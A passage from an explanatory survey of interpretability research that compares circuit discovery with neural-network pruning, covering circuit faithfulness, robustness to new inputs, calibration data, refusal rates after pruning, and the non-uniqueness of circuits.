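Gao and colleagues also looked at what the nodes do on ordinary text. In the circuit that closes strings, one node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, even across the general training text. This strongly supports the interpretation that the node records the type of quotation mark. However, they picked it as a particularly clear example and say that not all the nodes behave so consistently.

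They acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by a stricter standard, under which it should be possible to replace an irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text, not only its average. They found this standard much harder to meet in their early experiments.

Their best evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. According to their reading, one head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Because the circuit uses an average rather than a count, it should fail in predictable ways. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The model should therefore close a long enough nested list with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier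 comment should raise the average and can make the model close a flat list with two.

Both failures occurred. On long nested lists, the unpruned model closed one bracket where it should have closed two, and the activation that carries the average fell as the list grew, as the circuit implied. This task may not be typical, because Gao and colleagues chose it partly for its simple-looking circuit and then simplified that circuit further by hand. But the search selected nodes only for getting the task right, not for reproducing the full model's mistakes on lists outside the search data. The pronoun shortcut implied an equally definite prediction about same-gender prompts, but the full model's behavior contradicted it.

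## How pruned networks and circuits behave on new inputs

The two most informative checks on Gao-style circuits tested the bracket circuit on long nested lists and the pronoun circuit on same-gender prompts, both unlike the inputs used to find the circuits. Pruning researchers were slow to run such checks. For years, most reported average accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images, and by that measure pruning seemed to do almost no harm. Around 2019, some began to examine which inputs a pruned network gets wrong and what happens when the inputs change.

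### What average accuracy hides

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 unpruned image classifiers on ImageNet and another 30 at each of four pruning levels. They pruned by gradually removing the smallest weights during training. Two networks trained separately always differ a little, so the researchers needed groups of networks to tell the effect of pruning from ordinary variation.

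They first tested whether pruning reduced accuracy equally across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, then compared the pruned and unpruned networks with a t-test. They also recorded the label that each group of networks gave most often to each test image, and counted the images for which the two groups' labels differed.

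| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant shift | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At a 5% significance level, 1,000 tests should produce about 50 significant classes by chance, so the 68 classes in the 30% row are weak evidence of a real effect. The 637 in the last row can't be due to chance. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain, so a few classes accounted for most of the loss from compression.

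The image counts should also be compared with a baseline. Storing the weights at half precision lowered accuracy by 0.03 points but changed the predicted label of 2,019 images. The first two pruning levels changed about as many. At 90% pruning, the count was two and a half times the half-precision count, or about a tenth of the test set.

Many of the images that pruning affected were already difficult. Unpruned networks got only 39.81% of a sample of them right, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. The affected images more often had a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%), showed several objects (59% against 40%) or required a fine distinction, such as rock crab or fiddler crab (44% against 9%). Pruning therefore changed some answers where no single label was right.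 This is reassuring for an engineer, but not for someone who wants the small network to explain the large one, because an explanation has to reproduce the large network's doubtful answers as well as its good ones.

*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on text, using eight pruning methods on BERT and an older recurrent network. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, one of the better methods changed BERT's usual answer on 5% of the test items after removing half the weights, and on 13% after removing 90%. The affected texts tended to be longer and harder to read, and they came from both common and rare classes, though not the most frequent ones. Accuracy fell much further on these items than on the whole test set, but this is less striking than it sounds because the group includes only items whose answers changed.

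### Shifted and corrupted inputs

Hooker and colleagues also added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to the images. A network with 90% of its weights removed was 8% less accurate than an unpruned network when the brightness changed, and 40% less accurate under shot noise, a kind of graininess.

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, turned the measurement around. They asked how large a share of a network they could remove before its error rose by more than half a percentage point, first on normal images and then on corrupted ones. They retrained fully after each cut. These are the results for removing the smallest weights:

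| Network and images | Removable, normal images | Removable, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 needed only 2% of its weights on normal images but 19% on corrupted ones. WRN16-8, a wide network, also needed 2% on normal images, but hardly any more on corrupted ones. The figures for corrupted images are averages, and under some kinds of noise almost any pruning harmed ResNet20.

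The pruned networks nevertheless resembled their parent networks. On noisy images, a pruned network agreed with its parent more often than a separately trained network did. Liebenwein and colleagues also found the tenth of an image's pixels that mattered most to the parent and showed only those to the other networks. The pruned networks still classified the image confidently, unlike the separately trained one. So a subnetwork can rely on much the same evidence as its parent, pass several tests of similarity, and still fail sooner when the inputs change.

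When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine of the corruptions in training and retraining, the networks recovered much of their lost performance on the others. The researchers caution that the held-out corruptions came from the same four families as the training ones (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), and they expect less benefit on truly unfamiliar inputs.

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that the loss of robustness came from the particular pruning methods used. They compared six methods on five networks, with 50% to 95% of the weights removed, on CIFAR-10 and a corrupted version of it. Pruning gradually during training, or pruning after training and then fine-tuning, made networks less robust. But methods based on the lottery ticket work produced networks more robust than the unpruned originals. Methods that repeat the full training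 schedule after each cut gave moderate gains. The largest gains came from selecting a subnetwork of a randomly initialized network without training its weights, as Ramanujan and colleagues did.

The two results are harder to reconcile than they look, because Liebenwein and colleagues also describe repeating the full training schedule after every cut, which is essentially one of the methods that Diffenderfer and colleagues found to help. Network size may explain some of the difference. Diffenderfer and colleagues stress that the original network has to be large enough, and in Liebenwein and colleagues' table the wide network did far better than the small ResNet20. The measures also differ, since one paper reports average accuracy and the other uses a strict limit on the error.

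The pruning methods that improved robustness don't help circuit discovery much. They either retrain the surviving weights or start from an untrained network, so the resulting subnetworks don't explain an existing trained model. A circuit that is more robust than the model it came from also doesn't match that model's behavior.

### Why an averaged score misses rare parts

Suppose a search scores each part of a model by how much removing it lowers the logit difference, averaged over the prompts. Removing part R lowers the logit difference by 10 on 1% of prompts and has no effect on the rest, so R scores 0.1. Removing part S lowers it by 0.2 on every prompt, so S scores 0.2. The search therefore cuts R first, and the average falls by only 0.1. But GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is 3.56, so on the prompts where R matters, a drop of 10 would turn a typical right answer into a confidently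 wrong one.

Squaring the effects before averaging reverses the order, giving R a score of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and S a score of 0.04. Scores based on squared gradients share this advantage because they work in roughly the same way. But no formula helps if the sample has no prompts that use R. With 100 random prompts, the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and R then gets the same score as a disconnected part.

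This happened to the exception unit in Mozer and Smolensky's rule-plus-exception network, a unit that mattered on one input in sixteen. It can't directly explain Hooker and colleagues' results, because their method ranks weights by size, without using data. In their case the averaging probably happens earlier, during training. Training minimises the average loss, so it does little to increase a weight that helps with only a few unusual images, and that weight is small when the network is pruned.

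### Language models and the text used for scoring

Wanda and SparseGPT do use data, often just 128 passages. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* measured how much the choice of text matters. LLaMA-3.1-8B kept these shares of its original scores after SparseGPT removed 60% of its weights. C4 is a standard collection of web pages, and MetaMath is a set of maths problems.

| Text used for scoring | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths |
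|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| MetaMath | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Equal mixture of four kinds | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

When web pages were the sample text used for pruning, the model lost nearly all its ability to write code. The choice of text hardly affected its performance on commonsense questions, so anyone who tested only those would conclude that the choice hardly matters.

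SparseGPT's adjustments to the surviving weights could explain some of this, but Wanda makes no such adjustments. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Qwen2.5-7B pruned with Wanda kept 8.7% of its coding score when C4 was the calibration data and 46.1% when the mixture was. The choice of which weights to remove can therefore depend heavily on the data, even when the remaining weights aren't adjusted.

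Pruning methods differ in how much their results depend on the text used to score the model's parts. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) reports that SliceGPT is very sensitive to the scoring text, while ShortGPT, which removes whole layers, is much more stable. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) used WikiText-2 to choose 10% of the attention heads to remove, then tested the pruned models on a different dataset, LAMBADA. In Pythia-410M, perplexity rose by 30% with the best method, 239% with a greedy search, 405% with random choices and 548% with ranking by size. The greedy search had a spread of 207 points between runs, and in GPT-2 medium it did no better than random choices. A good selection can therefore carry over to new text, but a reasonable search method may not find one.

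Pruning with different data can change which components are kept without changing performance much. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) starts from models whose layers contain many "experts" and keeps eight per layer. Scoring the experts on a different kind of text changed 22% to 30% of the choices but moved final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. Distillation, which trains the small model to imitate the large one, may have evened out the differences. Either way, the final accuracy is weak evidence about whether the original model relied on those eight experts.

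### Rare knowledge

Facts are a natural place to look for parts like R, since a model uses any given fact only rarely. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) compared questions that a model has to answer from memory with questions whose answers are in the prompt. For a 5% relative loss of accuracy, pruning can remove 30–40% of the weights when the model answers from memory and 50–60% when the answer is in the prompt. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) similarly found that pruned models matched the originals on factual questions only up to 20–25% pruning, although the papers introducing the methods had claimed that 50–60% did no significant harm.

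Studies conflict on whether pruning removes the rarest facts first, which would fit the averaging argument. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) concludes that pruning removes rare answers first and leaves common knowledge. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) tested questions about famous and obscure entities and found nearly the opposite. The models still did better on famous entities after mild compression, but in almost all cases they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones.

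Part of this may be arithmetic. If accuracy falls from 50% to 30% on famous entities and from 20% to 14% on obscure ones, the model is still better on the famous ones, but it has kept 60% of its accuracy there and 70% on the others. The two papers may also be measuring different kinds of rarity. A question about an obscure person can have a very common answer, such as "politician", which a damaged model could still guess. If so, rare answers could disappear first even while accuracy on obscure entities seems to hold up. Neither paper tests the two kinds of rarity against each other on the same questions, so we can't safely conclude that pruning erases rare knowledge first.

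Memorised passages are a clearer case. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed the attention heads that mattered least for general language modelling, and the models could then recite far fewer passages of their training text word for word. Random removal sometimes erased even more, but it severely damaged the model's general ability. In one setting, GPT-2 XL retained 330 memorised passages after random removal and 473 after targeted removal. The loss of memorised text under targeted removal is what one would expect if some of the removed heads mattered a great deal on a few inputs but hardly at all on the sample used to measure their importance.

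### Refusals

Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, which are rare in ordinary text. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards.

A sixth of the 126 scoring examples came from the safety data, so a lack of unsafe prompts doesn't explain the damage. The score itself seems a likelier cause, because it measures how much a layer changes the direction of its input and not how that change affects the answer. The damage also extended beyond safety. The same models kept at most 7% of their scores in maths and 5% in function calling, where a model has to produce a correctly formatted request to another program. Models this badly damaged may simply be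 bad at phrasing a refusal.

Retraining didn't automatically restore the original behaviour. The unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a mixture with no safety data, the pruned version refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A single balanced score doesn't show this change, because the gain on harmless prompts offsets the loss on unsafe ones.

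Targeted pruning can raise or lower refusal rates. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) protected the parts of the model that matter for refusing. With 30% of the model removed, all three models tested refused more often than they did after ordinary pruning. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed parts that contribute to unsafe outputs, and refusals on one benchmark rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. These results suggest that safety behaviour isn't inherently fragile. Which behaviours survive depends on what the pruning score measures and which prompts are used to compute it.

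*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning can disable the circuit for a behaviour, or even reverse its effect, and that perplexity may rank a model with a reversed circuit as the less damaged of two models. Checking that the circuit's components are still present doesn't reveal this damage. The paper suggests that the damage might appear only on unfamiliar inputs, which is plausible but still a hypothesis.

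### Circuits on changed prompts

Testing a circuit on new prompts raises three separate questions: whether the circuit still matches the model's output, whether the model uses other parts on those prompts, and whether anyone meant the circuit to cover them. Researchers have found circuits that match the output even though the model uses different parts, and others that fail to match even though the model uses the same parts.

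In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit on prompts where it should fail. The circuit is supposed to discard whichever name appears twice. The DoubleIO prompts add a sentence such as "Mary was happy", which repeats the other name too and leaves no unrepeated name to output. The TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time. The table gives the average logit difference in favour of the right name.

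| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

The model does worse on the new prompts, but the circuit does not. If the two names are the only possible answers, a logit difference of 1.23 gives the correct name a probability of 77%, and a difference of 3.17 gives it 96%.

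Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition respond to both the second "Mary" and the second "John", and one of the S-inhibition heads, 8.6, divides its attention about equally between them. When researchers run the circuit, they keep the inputs to these heads only at the position of the second "John", the one repeated name in an original prompt, and replace the rest with averages. This removes the information that Mary was also repeated, which is what makes the prompt difficult. The circuit therefore suppresses John every time and is nearly always right.

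They then used Wang and colleagues' method to look for new circuits. The model used the same 26 heads on both kinds of prompt, with 10 extra edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. These edges carry the repeated mentions of Mary to the heads that detect repetition. Adding them lowers the circuit's logit difference to 77–78% of the model's, which is a better match than before but still not a close one.

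The missing edges are an extreme case of part R. An original IOI prompt doesn't contain a second "Mary", so an edge that starts there can't have any effect, and even careful scoring on those prompts would have missed it. The missing edges are familiar connections at a new position, and a circuit that kept its edges at every position would probably have included them. Nainani and colleagues' conclusion that the circuit generalises surprisingly well is fair for the heads, but the circuit as Wang and colleagues specified it overstates the model's performance on TripleIO by a factor of 2.6.

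Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) report the opposite case in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B for two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. The addition circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. When they ran the search on an equal mixture of the two tasks, it returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes.

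That circuit is mostly the two earlier circuits combined. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. It passes the usual test on both tasks, and someone who didn't know about the mixture might take it for one general mechanism. Averaging the scores had hidden that the model used different edges for different prompts.

Rai and colleagues then tested whether single tasks are also mixtures. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested each circuit on related variants. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the circuit for naming the contents of the first box mentioned scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth box.

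The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are hard to interpret. One circuit may contain the other, and some of the failures may be mild, because any shortfall larger than the noise counted as a failure. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Overlap between circuits is limited evidence of whether they share a mechanism. Circuits that transferred both ways typically shared 54% of their combined edges, compared with 45% for those that failed both ways, and two samples of the same kind of prompt can also give different circuits.

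*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studied addition in Gemma-2-2B without running any circuits on their own. Sun scored the model's roughly 79,000 edges separately for each of 64 combinations of digit lengths, from one digit plus one digit up to eight plus eight, and compared the rankings. Grouping combinations whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families, including one for sums with a longer first number and another for sums with a longer second number. A model that had really learned addition ought to treat these two families alike, since a + b equals b + a, but Gemma did not, and its accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 points when the lengths were swapped.

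The families match the accuracy, which suggests that they reflect something real. But the number of families depends on the cut-off (at 0.4 there is only one), and a correlation over 79,000 edges gives a lot of weight to the order of edges that do almost nothing. Sun's overall measure of stability also weights each kind of sum by how common it is, and he acknowledges that it treats the skills needed for rare kinds as unimportant. This is convenient for describing typical performance, but it means the measure ignores part R by definition.

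Some circuits keep working on new inputs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects. It worked on other sentence templates, on natural sentences, and on 13 subjects and 36 pairs of verb forms that were not used to find it. Activations from one template could also control agreement in another, which is stronger evidence than matching outputs because it suggests that the parts carry the same information in both. However, activations from the other templates worked in the simplest one, but activations from the simplest one did not work in the others. The circuit also failed when an adverb came just before the verb, which gives later research a specific case to study.

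*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes transfer to a related task among its six standard checks on a circuit, comparing the circuit's faithfulness scores on the new and old tasks. This is good practice, but a high ratio between the scores doesn't always mean good transfer. The IOI circuit on TripleIO has the worst mismatch in the table, yet a plain ratio of its two scores would be 2.59/0.90, or about 2.9.

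### The defence that a circuit covers one distribution

Researchers can reply that a circuit is only meant to explain how the model handles the prompts they used to find it. Before testing their circuits, Nainani and colleagues write that there is "no prior expectation for them to generalize". This position is reasonable, and Liebenwein and colleagues similarly advise engineers to prune fully only if they can account for every change in the inputs. If a model uses different parts for the first box and the eighth, a circuit for the first box can be entirely accurate for its own prompts and still be useless for others.

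People rarely limit their claims about a circuit to the prompts it was found on. Wang and colleagues describe IOI as an algorithm that isn't tied to any template. On a DoubleIO prompt, that algorithm leaves no name to output, yet GPT-2 small picks the right one with a probability of about 89%. Limiting the list of edges to the original prompts still leaves the algorithm wrong as a general description of how the model picks a name. It is safe to claim only that these edges give these outputs on these prompts, but that claim doesn't explain the outputs.

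New prompts can also reveal that a circuit was wrong about the old ones. The pronoun shortcut gives the same answers as the model's main rule whenever the two people have different genders, so comparing outputs on those prompts can't distinguish the two rules. The circuits that failed on same-gender prompts were therefore probably wrong about the original prompts too, unless the model switches rules between the two kinds of prompt, which one could check by looking at its activations. By contrast, the heads in the IOI circuit have much the same functions in the model on the original and new prompts. The circuit's error comes from an input that the original prompts didn't have, so it is incomplete but not mistaken about those prompts.

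The defence doesn't cover part R either, because the prompts that use R are in the distribution. A circuit without R fails on 1% of the prompts it is meant to explain, and an average won't show this. Collecting more varied prompts makes R more likely to get a score at all, but it also makes the search more likely to merge separate mechanisms, as it did with addition and boxes. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by their individual edge scores before looking for circuits, and treating each group as a guess about where the mechanism changes. In a group containing only the prompts that use R, R would score 10 and S would score 0.2, so R would stay in the circuit.

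## Many circuits for one behaviour, and tests that tell them apart

Two circuits can match a model equally well and still contain different parts. Pruning researchers found a similar problem in 2020, when they shuffled several pruning methods' choices of which weights to keep and accuracy barely changed.

### Shuffling the mask

A pruning method decides how many weights each layer keeps and which ones. Researchers can separate the two decisions by shuffling the mask within each layer. If a method keeps 100 of a layer's 1,000 weights, the shuffled version keeps 100 random ones. They then train both networks and compare them.

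Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* on three methods that train the surviving weights from their initial random values. SNIP and GraSP prune a network before any training. The lottery ticket method trains the network, keeps the largest weights and resets them. Shuffling did not reduce the accuracy of any of the three. The researchers also pruned networks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained them on real images, and accuracy still did not fall.

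So they dropped the scoring altogether. For a ResNet with L layers, they kept a share of layer l's weights proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), and picked the weights at random. With three layers, the formula gives shares in the ratio 12 to 6 to 2. These are the test accuracies for ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, where the unpruned network reached 94.6%:

| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
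|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | 92.6% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| SNIP | 92.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |
| GraSP | 92.8% | 91.8% | 89.2% |
| Random weights, fixed layer shares | 93.0% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Learning rate rewinding | 94.1% | 93.0% | 90.8% |

Learning rate rewinding, which keeps the trained values of the surviving weights and retrains from there, did better. When Su and colleagues shuffled those values among the surviving positions, accuracy at 90% pruning fell from 94.1% to 92.4%. The trained values clearly matter, but this check did not change the mask, so it is weaker evidence that the choice of positions matters.

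In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) shuffled masks that kept the largest weights of trained networks, and accuracy fell. But for four methods applied before training (SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and keeping the largest initial weights), shuffling the mask maintained or improved accuracy. Keeping the mask and drawing new starting weights did not lower accuracy for these methods either. With GraSP, accuracy did not fall even when the researchers kept the weights it ranked as least useful.

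SNIP scores each weight by the absolute value of weight × gradient, which is closely related to the 1988 relevance estimate and to attribution patching. Before training, its ranking was useful only for deciding how many weights to keep in each layer. When Frankle and colleagues trained the networks for a while before pruning them with the same formula, accuracy rose, and shuffling the masks within each layer reduced it more. A sensible formula and good final accuracy are therefore not enough to show that a ranking has found the important parts.

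The reasoning behind a method can also be wrong when the method works. SynFlow scores each weight by the strength of the paths that run through it. Shuffling destroys those paths but raised accuracy at extreme pruning levels in two networks. At a less extreme pruning level, SynFlow removed 31% of ResNet-20's neurons entirely, and shuffling reduced this to 1%.

In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021), Singh and Liu found that reinitializing the weights or shuffling the mask barely affects the distribution of the surviving weights. This makes sense because an untrained layer's weights are random draws, and none of them has a particular function yet. But masks from early pruning aren't always interchangeable. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes an early-pruning method whose masks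 performed worse when shuffled, especially when few weights were left.

These results apply less directly to circuits, because the pruned networks were trained further, and that training could adapt the weights to almost any set of connections. A circuit keeps its existing weights. Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 token-copying circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and the circuit did better every time. This is a weak test, because random edges often don't connect into working paths. A closer equivalent of the pruning check would shuffle a circuit's edges but keep the number in each layer the same.

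### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Which parts a circuit includes can matter even when more than one circuit works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, so it was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly.

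Next they worked out which logic gate each neuron in a circuit could be. A neuron can have several valid readings. Suppose it adds two on/off inputs, so it outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. Combinations of such choices gave an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. So even a test that intervenes on the network's internal states failed to pick out a single explanation.

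The totals probably overstate the disagreement, because a perfect circuit with a harmless extra edge counts as a second perfect circuit, and the OR and AND readings of an adding neuron are both partial descriptions of the same sum. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings grew from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. But training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. A language model is far larger than these networks and does far more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

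Méloux and colleagues note that if researchers aim to predict or control a model, any explanation that helps them do so may be good enough, even if there are several. But someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses needs a reason to prefer one explanation, and can't choose by accuracy when all of them are perfectly accurate.

### How much the prompts change the circuit

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but it is easy to rerun a search and see whether the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this with bootstrapping in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set with replacement, so each new set repeated some prompts and left out others. For each set, they searched for a circuit with EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients.

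The circuits were compared using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges each would have to share about 72 edges to get that score.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When each edge of GPT-2 small was patched directly, the standard deviation of its effect across prompts was often about half the mean. When plain EAP estimated these effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

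Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise, but a cut-off can magnify what remains. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, each score has a standard deviation as large as its mean, and the circuit has room for only one of them. With 100 prompts, the two averages have standard errors of about 0.10. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge scores higher about 36% of the time. Swapping two nearly equal edges may not matter much, so a low Jaccard index can occur even when the highest-scoring edges stay the same and only those near the cut-off change. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their measure, which treats all edges as equally important.

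Changing the settings of the search could matter even more. On a year-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of the method found circuits of 10 to 33 edges. Six of these circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so they looked equally good. But one of them had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the group's most central circuit.

The IOI results for the same model are less informative, because those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Their instability is poor evidence that more faithful circuits would also be unstable.

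Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of 100 edges must share at least 89 of them to score that high. They also distinguish instability from non-uniqueness. With enough prompts, a search would always put the edges scoring 1.00 and 0.95 in the right order. But if the output is max(a, b) and both parts always equal 1, there are two equally good circuits however many prompts we use. A search that always breaks the tie the same way would look perfectly stable but miss the other circuit.

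### When different edges share a mechanism

Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits reflect different mechanisms. Their models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is D. They sorted the vocabulary into four bands by frequency in the training text and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in five Pythia models.

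In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for pairs of circuits from the same band and 0.366 for pairs from different bands. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and all five models showed a difference. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

To check, the researchers started with the edges that all five conditions shared, then added the edges found for only one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band those edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the smallest model, 81% carried over. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The supposedly specialised edges were therefore useful for copying in general.

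The edges common to all five conditions gave only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. But edges found in three or more conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. The model seems to have several interchangeable routes, and ACDC keeps different ones on different runs.

A control experiment checked whether the test could detect separate mechanisms, using small transformers trained on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing MLPs damaged only the memorised answers. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated circuits for the same rule, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The test can therefore detect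 separate mechanisms when the separation is this clear, although a pretrained model may mix them more subtly.

The copying results are good evidence that different edge sets can share a mechanism, but they don't prove that the computation is identical in every band. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions. Another test swapped activations between bands at the final token. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time. But the reported swaps were in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model. By then the activation may already contain the answer, so the swap could succeed even if earlier layers had computed it differently in each band.

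A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement also found that 94% to 99% of the benefit carried over between bands. Shared parts don't prove a shared mechanism either. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same IOI head could carry different internal signals on different sentence templates.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposed three strict tests and applied them to two circuits in transformers compiled with Tracr and four circuits that researchers had found by hand in trained models.

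| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit gets a better task score than the full model. If the two are equivalent, this should happen on about half of the prompts, and the circuit passes if it happens on 40% to 60% of them. The size of the differences doesn't affect the result, so a circuit whose logit difference is 5 higher than the model's on half the prompts and 5 lower on the rest would pass, while one that is 0.01 lower on every prompt would fail.

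The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. This can reveal a missing backup. In the two-part model, where B supplies whatever A leaves out, removing A leaves the output unchanged, so a circuit made of A alone fails. But as with DiscoGP's removal test, a circuit can also pass simply because removing it breaks the model.

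The minimality test checks for unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of the new edges. An edge of the original circuit should matter more than at least 90% of these random additions. But a backup edge can look unnecessary too. If a circuit contains both parts of max(a, b), removing either one changes nothing, so the test would flag both. Wang and colleagues' older definition avoids this by letting researchers remove other parts first. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the year circuit's without much loss, but some of those edges may be backups that the model really has.

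Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant problem. A bad circuit could pass if the test uses too few prompts, and the researchers did not measure how often this happens.

The IOI and year circuits were also significantly more faithful than random circuits that kept 90% of the model. But random circuits break easily. If a task needs 30 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each with a probability of 90%, it keeps all 30 only 4% of the time. The researchers built their random circuits from whole paths, so the exact figure would differ, but outperforming them is still much easier than it looks. The result supports the researchers' modest conclusion that the circuits are far from random.

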